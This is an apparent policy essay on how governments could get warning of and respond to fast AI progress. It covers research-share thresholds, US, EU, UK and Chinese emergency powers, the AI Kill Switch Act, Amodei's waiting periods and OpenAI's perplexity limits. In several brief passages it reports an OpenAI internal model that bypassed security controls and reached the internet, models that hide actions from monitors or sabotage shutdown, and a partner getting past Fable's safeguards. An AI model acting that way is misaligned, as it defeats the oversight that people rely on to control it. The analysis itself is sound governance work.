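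A share can't keep doubling, so officials should calculate the margin from the odds, which are the AI-led share divided by the rest. Anthropic's share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, which multiplied the odds at least 35-fold and doubled them about every 1.2 months. At that rate, a response that takes two months would have to start at about 56 percent to be ready by 80 percent, where the odds are 4 to 1. A nine-month response would have to start at about 2 percent, when officials could infer very little from the share about what was coming.

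Thresholds of 25 and 50 percent would leave a little room for error. At Anthropic's rate, a company would take just under two months to go from 25 to 50 percent and about 2.4 months to go from 50 to 80.

- **At 25 percent,** the company has two weeks to open its compute records to government inspectors and let them interview staff. The inspectors report within eight weeks of the crossing. The company also submits a plan for checking the work if AI takes over more of it.
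- **At 50 percent,** the company may not give AI-led research more compute or hand AI any new kinds of research. The regulator can waive this only with written reasons and another agency's agreement, and the waiver lapses after 90 days.

The limits should end when the company provides evidence of control. The AI-led share will probably keep rising as models improve, so limits that lasted until it fell could become permanent by accident. Legislators might instead require staff to catch 95 percent of the errors that evaluators plant in AI-led work in each of three consecutive monthly tests. Evaluators would also have to find that the company was progressing less than 1.5 times as fast as before. The company could then expand AI's role by a set amount before the next round of tests. These figures are illustrative, and setting real ones would require trials.

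Now suppose a company passes 50 percent the day after an annual review. Even with a standing technical team, the response could take 17 months:

**12 months to detect + 2 to decide + 3 to implement = 17 months**

The trigger would cut the response time from 17 months to two. Monthly measurement accounts for 11 of the 15 months saved, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because officials who measured monthly and deliberated afterwards would need six months to respond, and the company would pass 80 percent in 2.4 months.

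By its own ratings, Anthropic would have crossed the first threshold by August 2026. Reviewers who checked annually in February would have found a share below 1 percent and not checked again until February 2027. However, the growth rate comes from only two figures, and one better model could put a company past both thresholds between monthly measurements. The rule should therefore also require a measurement before a company starts using a new model for research.

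Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a pause on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Under the rule above, the agent that runs experiments would normally count towards the AI-led share, and a coding agent under an engineer's close direction would not. The line is somewhat arbitrary, but inspectors could apply it. Amodei's later proposal for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its successors, which Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*, would need a similar definition.

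### Gamed and outdated thresholds

Companies will try to stay below the thresholds, and to some extent legislators should want them to. A developer that kept more people in charge of its research, and had them check the work, would be like a bank that held extra capital. If those people merely clicked "approve", the AI-led share of the research would fall and nothing else would change. Evaluators could catch some of this by checking how long each approval took and how much compute the agents used.

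Thresholds also outlast the conditions they were written for. The bank capital thresholds were the same in 2011 as in 1992, although researchers had pointed out their weaknesses in the 1990s. The EU's compute threshold is already becoming outdated. Legislators therefore need a trigger for revising the rules themselves.

The law professor Thibault Schrepel proposes revising the EU's AI Act when the number of reported incidents, or small companies' compliance costs, pass a set level (*Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, The Regulatory Review). In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) reviewed eight EU digital laws and found that the triggers for revising them were almost entirely discretionary. Six use phrases such as "where necessary", and only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight. He wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil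 society groups to have that power too, once an indicator passes its threshold.

The cost trigger is a useful addition because it could lead legislators to relax a rule when progress stalls and a danger signal would not go off. The incident trigger has more problems. It responds only after something has gone wrong, and the count can rise just because companies report more. For example, OpenAI's search of its old records would have looked like a surge in incidents even if its agents had begun to behave better. Incident numbers are therefore a reasonable basis for starting a review but a poor one for automatic restrictions.

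### Misfires and reluctant legislators

GAO points out that false alarms can put healthy banks through expensive and unnecessary measures. An AI company could lose months of research because evaluators misjudged a sample. The 25 percent step limits this harm because it brings only inspections and paperwork. A second team could rate the records again before the 50 percent step. The nuclear guidance also exempts planned work that pushes a reading over a threshold as expected. An AI rule could similarly exempt a controlled test of autonomous research if the company told officials beforehand.

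A trigger can also fail to go off when it should. Bank regulators may treat a bank as if it were in a lower capital category when they find it in an unsafe condition, and AI officials should have similar discretion. But discretion can't replace the trigger, since bank regulators could act early before the triggers existed and often didn't.

Legislators may be reluctant to commit to a step before they know the circumstances. They can still amend or repeal the rule, but opponents would have to win a vote to stop the step, whereas without the rule its supporters would have to win one to start it. Some officials may welcome being bound. Federal regulators told GAO that prompt corrective action helped state regulators close failing banks despite often heavy pressure to give the banks more time. An AI regulator would probably face similar pressure from a large developer.

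An automatic freeze on research looks unlikely in the United States for now, because Congress accepted triggers for banks only after an expensive crisis and the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release. The inspection triggered when AI leads 25 percent of the research would be easier to pass because it restricts nothing. At Anthropic's rate, it would begin about four months before AI led 80 percent.

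## Emergency powers and their limits

Legislators can set triggers only for dangers they have thought of. If AI suddenly improves at a skill that nobody was measuring, officials need emergency authority, which is a legal power, usually temporary, to act faster or more forcefully than ordinary rules allow.

Suppose a US company tells the federal government on a Monday that its unreleased AI model can help people design dangerous viruses. By Friday, officials want the company to stop training the model, stop using it internally, and protect its weights from theft. The main federal emergency laws they might use were passed between 1934 and 1977.

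### American emergency statutes

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency with a signature, and doesn't define what counts as one. The declaration makes available powers from more than a hundred provisions in other laws, and the president has to name the provisions he is using. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, but the president can veto that.

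The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The Act would suit a case in which a foreign group had stolen a model's weights, but it suits the San Francisco case badly because both the company and the danger are American. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers.

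The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without declaring an emergency. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains that the president has to find only that a step is "necessary or appropriate" for the national defence, a term Congress has widened to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In the first few days of a crisis, the Act's most useful power would be to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Officials could use it to ask for a model's test results and find out who has access to its weights.

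Stopping the training run would be harder. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government routinely puts its own orders ahead of other customers', but that only gets it a product sooner. The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. On a very broad reading, he could assign the company's data centres to other work and leave the training run with no chips. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts are sceptical when the government claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs, partly on that ground. Congress had extended the Act only through September, so a president also depends on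 Congress to renew it.

Under Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who has proclaimed a national emergency can close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Bullock and colleagues think this might extend to computers and servers, but consider the power unlikely to be used. The text covers only devices "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", because Congress was worried in 1951 about enemy aircraft navigating by American signals. A companion provision lets the president close wire communications during a war or threat of war. That could cut off a model's users, but the company could keep training on site.

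California's governor might also act. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, state emergency statutes often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many let the governor suspend regulatory statutes and commandeer private property. California's law requires "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril". A governor who commandeered a data centre could probably stop a training run, but state officials would have little of the expertise or intelligence needed to handle the AI system inside.

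### The Fable order

The government's most forceful intervention so far relied on export law, which needs no declared emergency. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that on June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

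Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters are quick because they require no public finding or consultation.

The order's legal basis was weaker than its speed suggests. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. Under the export rules, letting a foreigner in the United States use a technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology to them. People who query Fable never see its weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can partly copy a model by training their own on its answers. But the same rules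 exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. The government hadn't published its reasons, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

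A letter like this would do little about the unreleased model. It could bar the company's foreign employees from accessing the weights, but Americans could continue the training. It might also exclude some of the people needed to make the model safe.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a power designed for AI on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an emergency would go roughly as follows:

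1. The company reports a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred.
3. The secretary orders a proportionate response, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down.
4. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and records, and warns users. It faces fines of up to $20 million a day if it refuses.
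5. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to petition a federal appeals court.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would have to build a way to shut down its model and do so when ordered. The government wouldn't get its own switch or direct access to the company's servers.

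The bill would not help on the Monday, because a dangerous new ability doesn't count as an incident. The model must first do something like sabotage a shutdown instruction or cause ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Behavior in structured tests doesn't count, and the bill covers only AI systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

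In other respects the definition is too loose. A model that hides any action from a monitor, or pursues any goal its operator didn't intend, causes a covered incident even if it does no harm. A company running thousands of agents probably has such incidents often. A hostile secretary could therefore find grounds to act against almost any large developer, although the order would have to be proportionate. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders.

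### From alert to recall in the EU

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of outside experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. After informing a board of the member states, the Commission can then demand documents from the developer under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92.

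Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer that refuses a measure faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

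None of these articles sets a timetable. If the panel took two weeks to agree on an alert, obtaining documents took four, the evaluation took eight, and the dialogue and decision took another four, the process would last 18 weeks, and capability that doubled every four months would have slightly more than doubled. These durations are guesses, and the Commission could go faster. Article 93 requires an evaluation before mitigation measures but does not expressly require one before a restriction or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, the Commission might therefore restrict a model within two weeks, though with a greater risk of losing in court.

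A restriction or recall also works best against a model on the European market. If the developer used its model only in its own offices in California, the Commission would have little to restrict.

### Britain and China

Britain's broadest emergency power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make almost any regulation that Parliament could make if an emergency has happened or is about to, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. These time limits are tighter than any in the American statutes. But to use the power in response to a model's new ability, ministers would have to argue that the ability meant serious harm was about to occur. The government didn't use the power even during the Covid pandemic.

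The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would give ministers a narrower power. They could issue binding directions to data centres and other regulated services when a threat to those services' computer systems endangered national security. This power would be better suited to dealing with an attempt to steal model weights than with a company's decision to keep training a model.

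China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, and two months later Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. The plan covers every kind of disaster. It sorts emergencies into four levels of severity and assigns responsibility for them, but doesn't specify which AI capability would activate it. The Chinese government could presumably stop a domestic developer within hours regardless of the plan, but foreign governments might not learn that it had done so, or why.

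The table shows how these powers might apply to the unreleased model in San Francisco. The times start when officials decide to act. Most entries are interpretations of laws that no court has yet applied to AI.

| Power | Stop training and internal use | Keep the weights safe | Time to issue an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only through a foreign interest | Can block transfers to foreigners | Days |
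| Defense Production Act | Arguable, by reallocating data centres | Can demand information about security | Days |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Doubtful | No clear power | Days |
| State emergency statutes | Possibly, by commandeering property | Possibly, by the same means | Hours or days |
| Export controls | Only for foreign staff | Can bar transfers abroad | Hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Not before an incident | Not before an incident | Days, but only after an incident |
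| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Doubtful if the model isn't on the EU market | Doubtful for the same reason | 2 to 18 weeks |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Not outside the UK | Not outside the UK | Days |

### Preparing to carry out an order

Even a clear legal power is of little use if officials don't know which buildings hold the model. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil and colleagues examined whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to sudden AI threats. They recommend explicit plans for each kind of threat, and advisers who can brief senior security officials quickly. They also want researchers to establish what the government would need to know if it had to halt development of a dangerous system quickly, such as where the major data centres are, and whether it could shut one down in time.

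Chan and colleagues suggest working out with data-centre operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. A data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as the developer, so stopping one job would do much less damage than cutting the power. They also recommend that companies run some tests and research systems on isolated networks, which would make it harder for a model to escape or be stolen before an order arrived.

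RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) covers detection, escalation and containment, and recommends that governments and companies prepare for all three before an incident. Another RAND paper from the same year examines last-resort measures against an AI that has already spread around the world, including shutting down the internet, and gives a pessimistic assessment of all of them. This is a strong reason to secure model weights before debating anything else.

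### The case against emergency powers

A government can use an emergency power to make AI more dangerous. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it refused. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quotes Vanderbilt lawyer Joel Dodge as saying the government had never used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*.

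Officials may also favour some companies over others. The administration reportedly had no plans to apply the June export order to other models with similar cyber skills, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written power could let a government slow research everywhere except at one favoured company. Even a short halt would matter in a close race. If capability doubles every four months, a company that stops for two months falls about 30 percent behind where it would have been. Rivals would therefore have a reason to lobby for such an order, which would make their technical advice to the government hard to trust.

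Others doubt that an emergency power would work in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since it was over within three days and the bill allows 15 days for a report. His objection is weaker for a capability jump inside a company, because weeks may pass before anyone misuses the model. Thierer also expects companies to meet the government's shutdown standard and then stop competing on safety. That could happen, but companies can still compete on everything the standard doesn't cover.

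Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. California's Covid emergency lasted almost three years. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that the act, which was meant to mobilise industry for war, has become a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

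AI policy may already be moving in this direction without a declared emergency. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises Trump's June executive order for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October the administration still hadn't published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models were covered.

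### Limits on the powers

The Cato Institute's October 2026 proposals for state emergency powers address several of these objections. A governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and fresh evidence. Legislators would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

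These limits come partly from the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and legislatures in Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits. These changes came after governors had used the powers, and by then people's views on the rules depended heavily on their views of the governor.

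Cato says its reforms wouldn't stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis, but the requirement for independent evidence might. On the Monday, the only evidence is the company's own warning, which Cato thinks shouldn't be enough without independent scrutiny. A standing technical team could check the warning, but probably not by the end of the day.

One solution is to let the length of an order depend on the strength of the evidence. Suppose that stopping a real danger is worth as much as 50 days of a company's research, and that an unnecessary halt costs the company one day's research for each day it lasts. If p is the probability that the danger is real, a halt is worthwhile for up to

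**50 × p / (1 − p) days**

The table uses the probabilities from the earlier example of false alarms.

| Evidence | Chance that the danger is real | Longest worthwhile halt |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 5% | Under 3 days |
| One signpost goes off | 30% | About 3 weeks |
| Two of three signposts go off | 63% | About 12 weeks |

The value of 50 days is invented, and for an engineered virus it would be far too low. But the calculation suggests that officials could reasonably issue a very short order on weak evidence and use the time to get better evidence. A workable law might have these terms:

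- **The first 72 hours.** The secretary of homeland security can act alone on a company's warning or a government test. The company must lock down the weights, preserve its records, and suspend training and internal use of the model, except for work to make it safe. It can save the half-trained model and resume later, so a false alarm costs it little more than time.
- **Up to 14 days.** The order continues only if an independent technical body finds the danger credible and a second agency agrees. The company can have a judge review the evidence in private.
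- **After 14 days.** The order lapses unless Congress approves it, and each extension needs new evidence.

The last condition is the riskiest, because a divided Congress could let an order lapse while the danger remained. A longer limit, such as 60 days, would reduce that risk but give an unjustified order more time to do harm. Congress could also use that time to pass a permanent rule, which would be a better basis for a long restriction than repeated extensions.

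### Whether defined powers are safer

Supporters of such a law argue that a power defined in advance is safer than one improvised in a crisis. The Fable order is evidence for this. Commerce used a rule written for another purpose, kept its evidence secret and named no standard Anthropic could meet to get its models back. A law with the terms above would have required an independent body to examine the disputed evidence within three days. It might also have spared American users, whom the government hadn't asked Anthropic to cut off.

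Sceptics can point to two laws that Congress passed in the 1970s to rein in older, looser powers, the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Presidents have since used them to keep emergencies going for decades and to impose tariffs. The Supreme Court stopped most of the tariffs, but only about a year after Trump imposed the first of them. A year's delay would be far too long for a developer under an unlawful order, because its rivals' models could be eight times as capable by then.

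However, this history is mainly a warning about weak limits. The National Emergencies Act lets the president renew an emergency himself, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority to end it over his veto. Under the terms above, an order would end unless a majority in both houses voted to keep it.

Even without a new law, the government could withdraw a model from everyone within hours, as it has already done. A new law would remove the danger of that power only if it replaced the older powers. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't replace them, so a president who couldn't meet its conditions could still send another export letter. To limit that power, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to shut down or withdraw an American model in an emergency, or at least apply the same time limits and independent review to export controls and the Defense Production Act.

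## Limits on the pace of development

Governments can meet the warning-time condition by preparing better, so that they respond faster, or by slowing AI development, so that they have more warning. Planners would call slowing development a shaping action, because it keeps the incremental-progress assumption true.

The condition also shows how much slowing would be enough. If officials place a signpost a certain number of doublings below the danger, they can respond in time as long as

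**doubling time ≥ response time / doublings of warning**

With three doublings of warning, the nine-month response from the earlier examples is fast enough if capability takes at least three months to double. A government with a standing technical team, which needs five and a half months, could cope with a doubling time of just under two months. On this reasoning, regulators need AI progress to stay below a certain speed, but they don't need it to stop.

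### Amodei's waiting period

A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted them to use the extra time to tighten internal security and monitoring, improve testing, and research how to control models and understand what happens inside them. He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would have to show that it had particular safety properties before developing it further.

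On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. ot.gr (2026) reports that regulators could extend this period. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that complied could still be sued for harm they caused.

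Anthropic is trying a shorter limit. Its commitment, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers the first 14 days after it trains each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The commitment exempts work on safety, security and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). Anthropic may lengthen the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

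### What a waiting period limits

Each generation of models has to exist before it can help build the next. If every generation must wait 60 days, at most about six generations fit in a year (365/60), and a 90-day wait reduces that to four. Training time would lower these numbers further. A company that needed three months to train each model and then waited 90 days would produce about two generations a year.

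A legal minimum on the time per generation of AI systems would matter most if automation made everything else much faster. It would stop that time from shrinking towards zero, which Ord identified as the condition for progress to become infinite.

A waiting period would not limit how much each generation improves. In the earlier example, four three-month generations made software 1,024 times as good in a year. A 90-day wait would still allow all four if research and training took almost no time. The table also ignores training time. It shows the minimum warning each waiting period would guarantee if the signpost were three doublings below the dangerous level.

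| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Warning if each generation doubles capability | Warning if each generation is eight times as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 9 months | 3 months |

If each generation only doubles capability, a 90-day wait is just long enough for the government that takes nine months to respond, and a 60-day wait is enough for a government with a standing team. If each generation increases capability eightfold, both governments would respond too late under any of these waiting periods. The waiting periods would also give companies a reason to combine improvements into fewer, larger steps.

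In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods for new AI models, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could reach superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Amodei had hoped that pacing development might gain a year or two.

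This result comes from one model, but four months could still be useful. In the accelerating example, the nine-month response that began when the pace doubled came about six weeks too late, so a 126-day delay before the tenfold speedup would have given it enough time.

A law would also have to define what counts as a new model, because a company could retrain an internal model every night and call it the same model for months. Legislators could address both this problem and that of bigger steps by basing the length of the wait on the gain in capability. If the wait were 60 days for every doubling of capability, a model eight times as capable as the last would require a 180-day wait. This approach would require a measure of capability that both companies and officials trust.

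### Perplexity as a speed gauge

OpenAI has proposed such a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are N of them, then

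**log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N**

A lower figure is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The middle column is calculated from these levels, on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities |
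|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects important new ones |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within it until they can monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He thinks AI could help produce rapid advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as soon as 2027.

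*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) notes that the chief scientist named no first limit and no starting date. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that the proposal doesn't settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further eight days later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit (2026), the limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might lose control of a system they couldn't understand. The limits could loosen as human abilities and confidence in safety grew. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea", and it is much further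 from a workable rule than Pachocki's.

A perplexity limit can account for more efficient training methods, which the compute thresholds in current laws miss. If a developer finds a way to train a better model with less compute, perplexity usually falls, whether a person or an AI had the idea.

### Why perplexity can miss progress

The main weakness of a perplexity test is that it doesn't measure gains from longer reasoning, because the model has to predict each token of someone else's text immediately. A model might solve 20 percent of a set of problems when it answers at once and 80 percent when it can reason for an hour, but its perplexity would be the same in both cases. Pachocki acknowledges this himself, according to Mint's *Explained*.

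Models have already improved a great deal with little change in perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Epoch's index rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, so a limit just below GPT-4's perplexity score would have allowed most of that progress. Perplexity has been falling again since GPT-5.3, which would make the measure more useful now, but developers would still need a second limit based on what a model can do with a fixed amount of reasoning.

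The figures are also hard to compare across companies. Models from different developers split the same text into tokens differently, and Anthropic's use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90, while the one that splits it into 1,300 has 0.69 and seems to have reached the range where OpenAI expects new abilities.

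This problem looks solvable. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies split text the same way.

A harder problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. It is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and as models approach it, the same drop in score removes a larger share of the avoidable error. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would have removed half of its avoidable error. The next model could halve the remainder by reaching 0.65, a drop half as large. Limits placed at equal intervals would then allow larger and larger proportional gains between them.

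### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams (2026), it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. This is evidently the strict-default bill described earlier, which ties the pause to a new federal department.

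The pause is the only one of these proposals that would completely halt development while regulators prepare. It would also give companies, and any president friendly to them, a strong reason to get the department working. The permanent ban would be harder to apply. Models already outperform most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, so officials would have to decide how many abilities a system needs to count as superintelligent, and measure those abilities before a company had built the system.

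### Pauses and delays in 2026

Companies have held back some work without any law. The table lists what they have said about it.

| Company | When | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | Release of Mythos |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Anthropic | November to at least January | Pretraining of its next frontier model |
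| Anthropic | Announced by November 30 | Full internal deployment of one frontier model, and general release of new ones |
| Anthropic | 14 days after training each new frontier model | Use of that model for research on capabilities |

OpenAI paused some work after an internal model bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost".

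Anthropic says that no incident caused its six-week pretraining delay. During the delay, it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That was a good use of the time, though the number doesn't show how many of the issues were serious.

Neither company stopped selling new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The companies replied to such complaints that they had promised to pace their work, not to stop it.

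Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google regained its place at the front while its rivals were holding work back. The timing doesn't prove that the pauses let Google catch up, because earlier investments and AI's help with research could also explain the recovery.

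### Rivals at home and in China

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. If capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves a developer with about 21 percent less capability than it would have had. Amodei calls such a delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had promised to slow down only if every rival did the same.

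A law would make every developer in the United States wait equally long, so none would fall behind the others by waiting. A private agreement to wait might be illegal, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei therefore suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind American ones. If they kept going at full speed while a 60-day waiting period delayed the Americans by the 126 days in Gould and Bostock's model, the lead would shrink to between two and three months. ChinaTalk expects it to shrink by less, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American ones slowed down. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and pick up published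 ideas. Without that help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

Amodei's waiting period restricts a developer's own research but not its sales. If Anthropic sold a new model during the 90 days, a Chinese company that got access to it could use it for research before Anthropic could. Congress might therefore have to delay the release as well. According to ChinaTalk, longer delays before release would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it.

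### Whether outsiders could check

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify Anthropic's delay, since they never saw the original November date and won't see the training start. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, in which it told investors that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. A company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. But Mowshowitz found a passage in the same document saying that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

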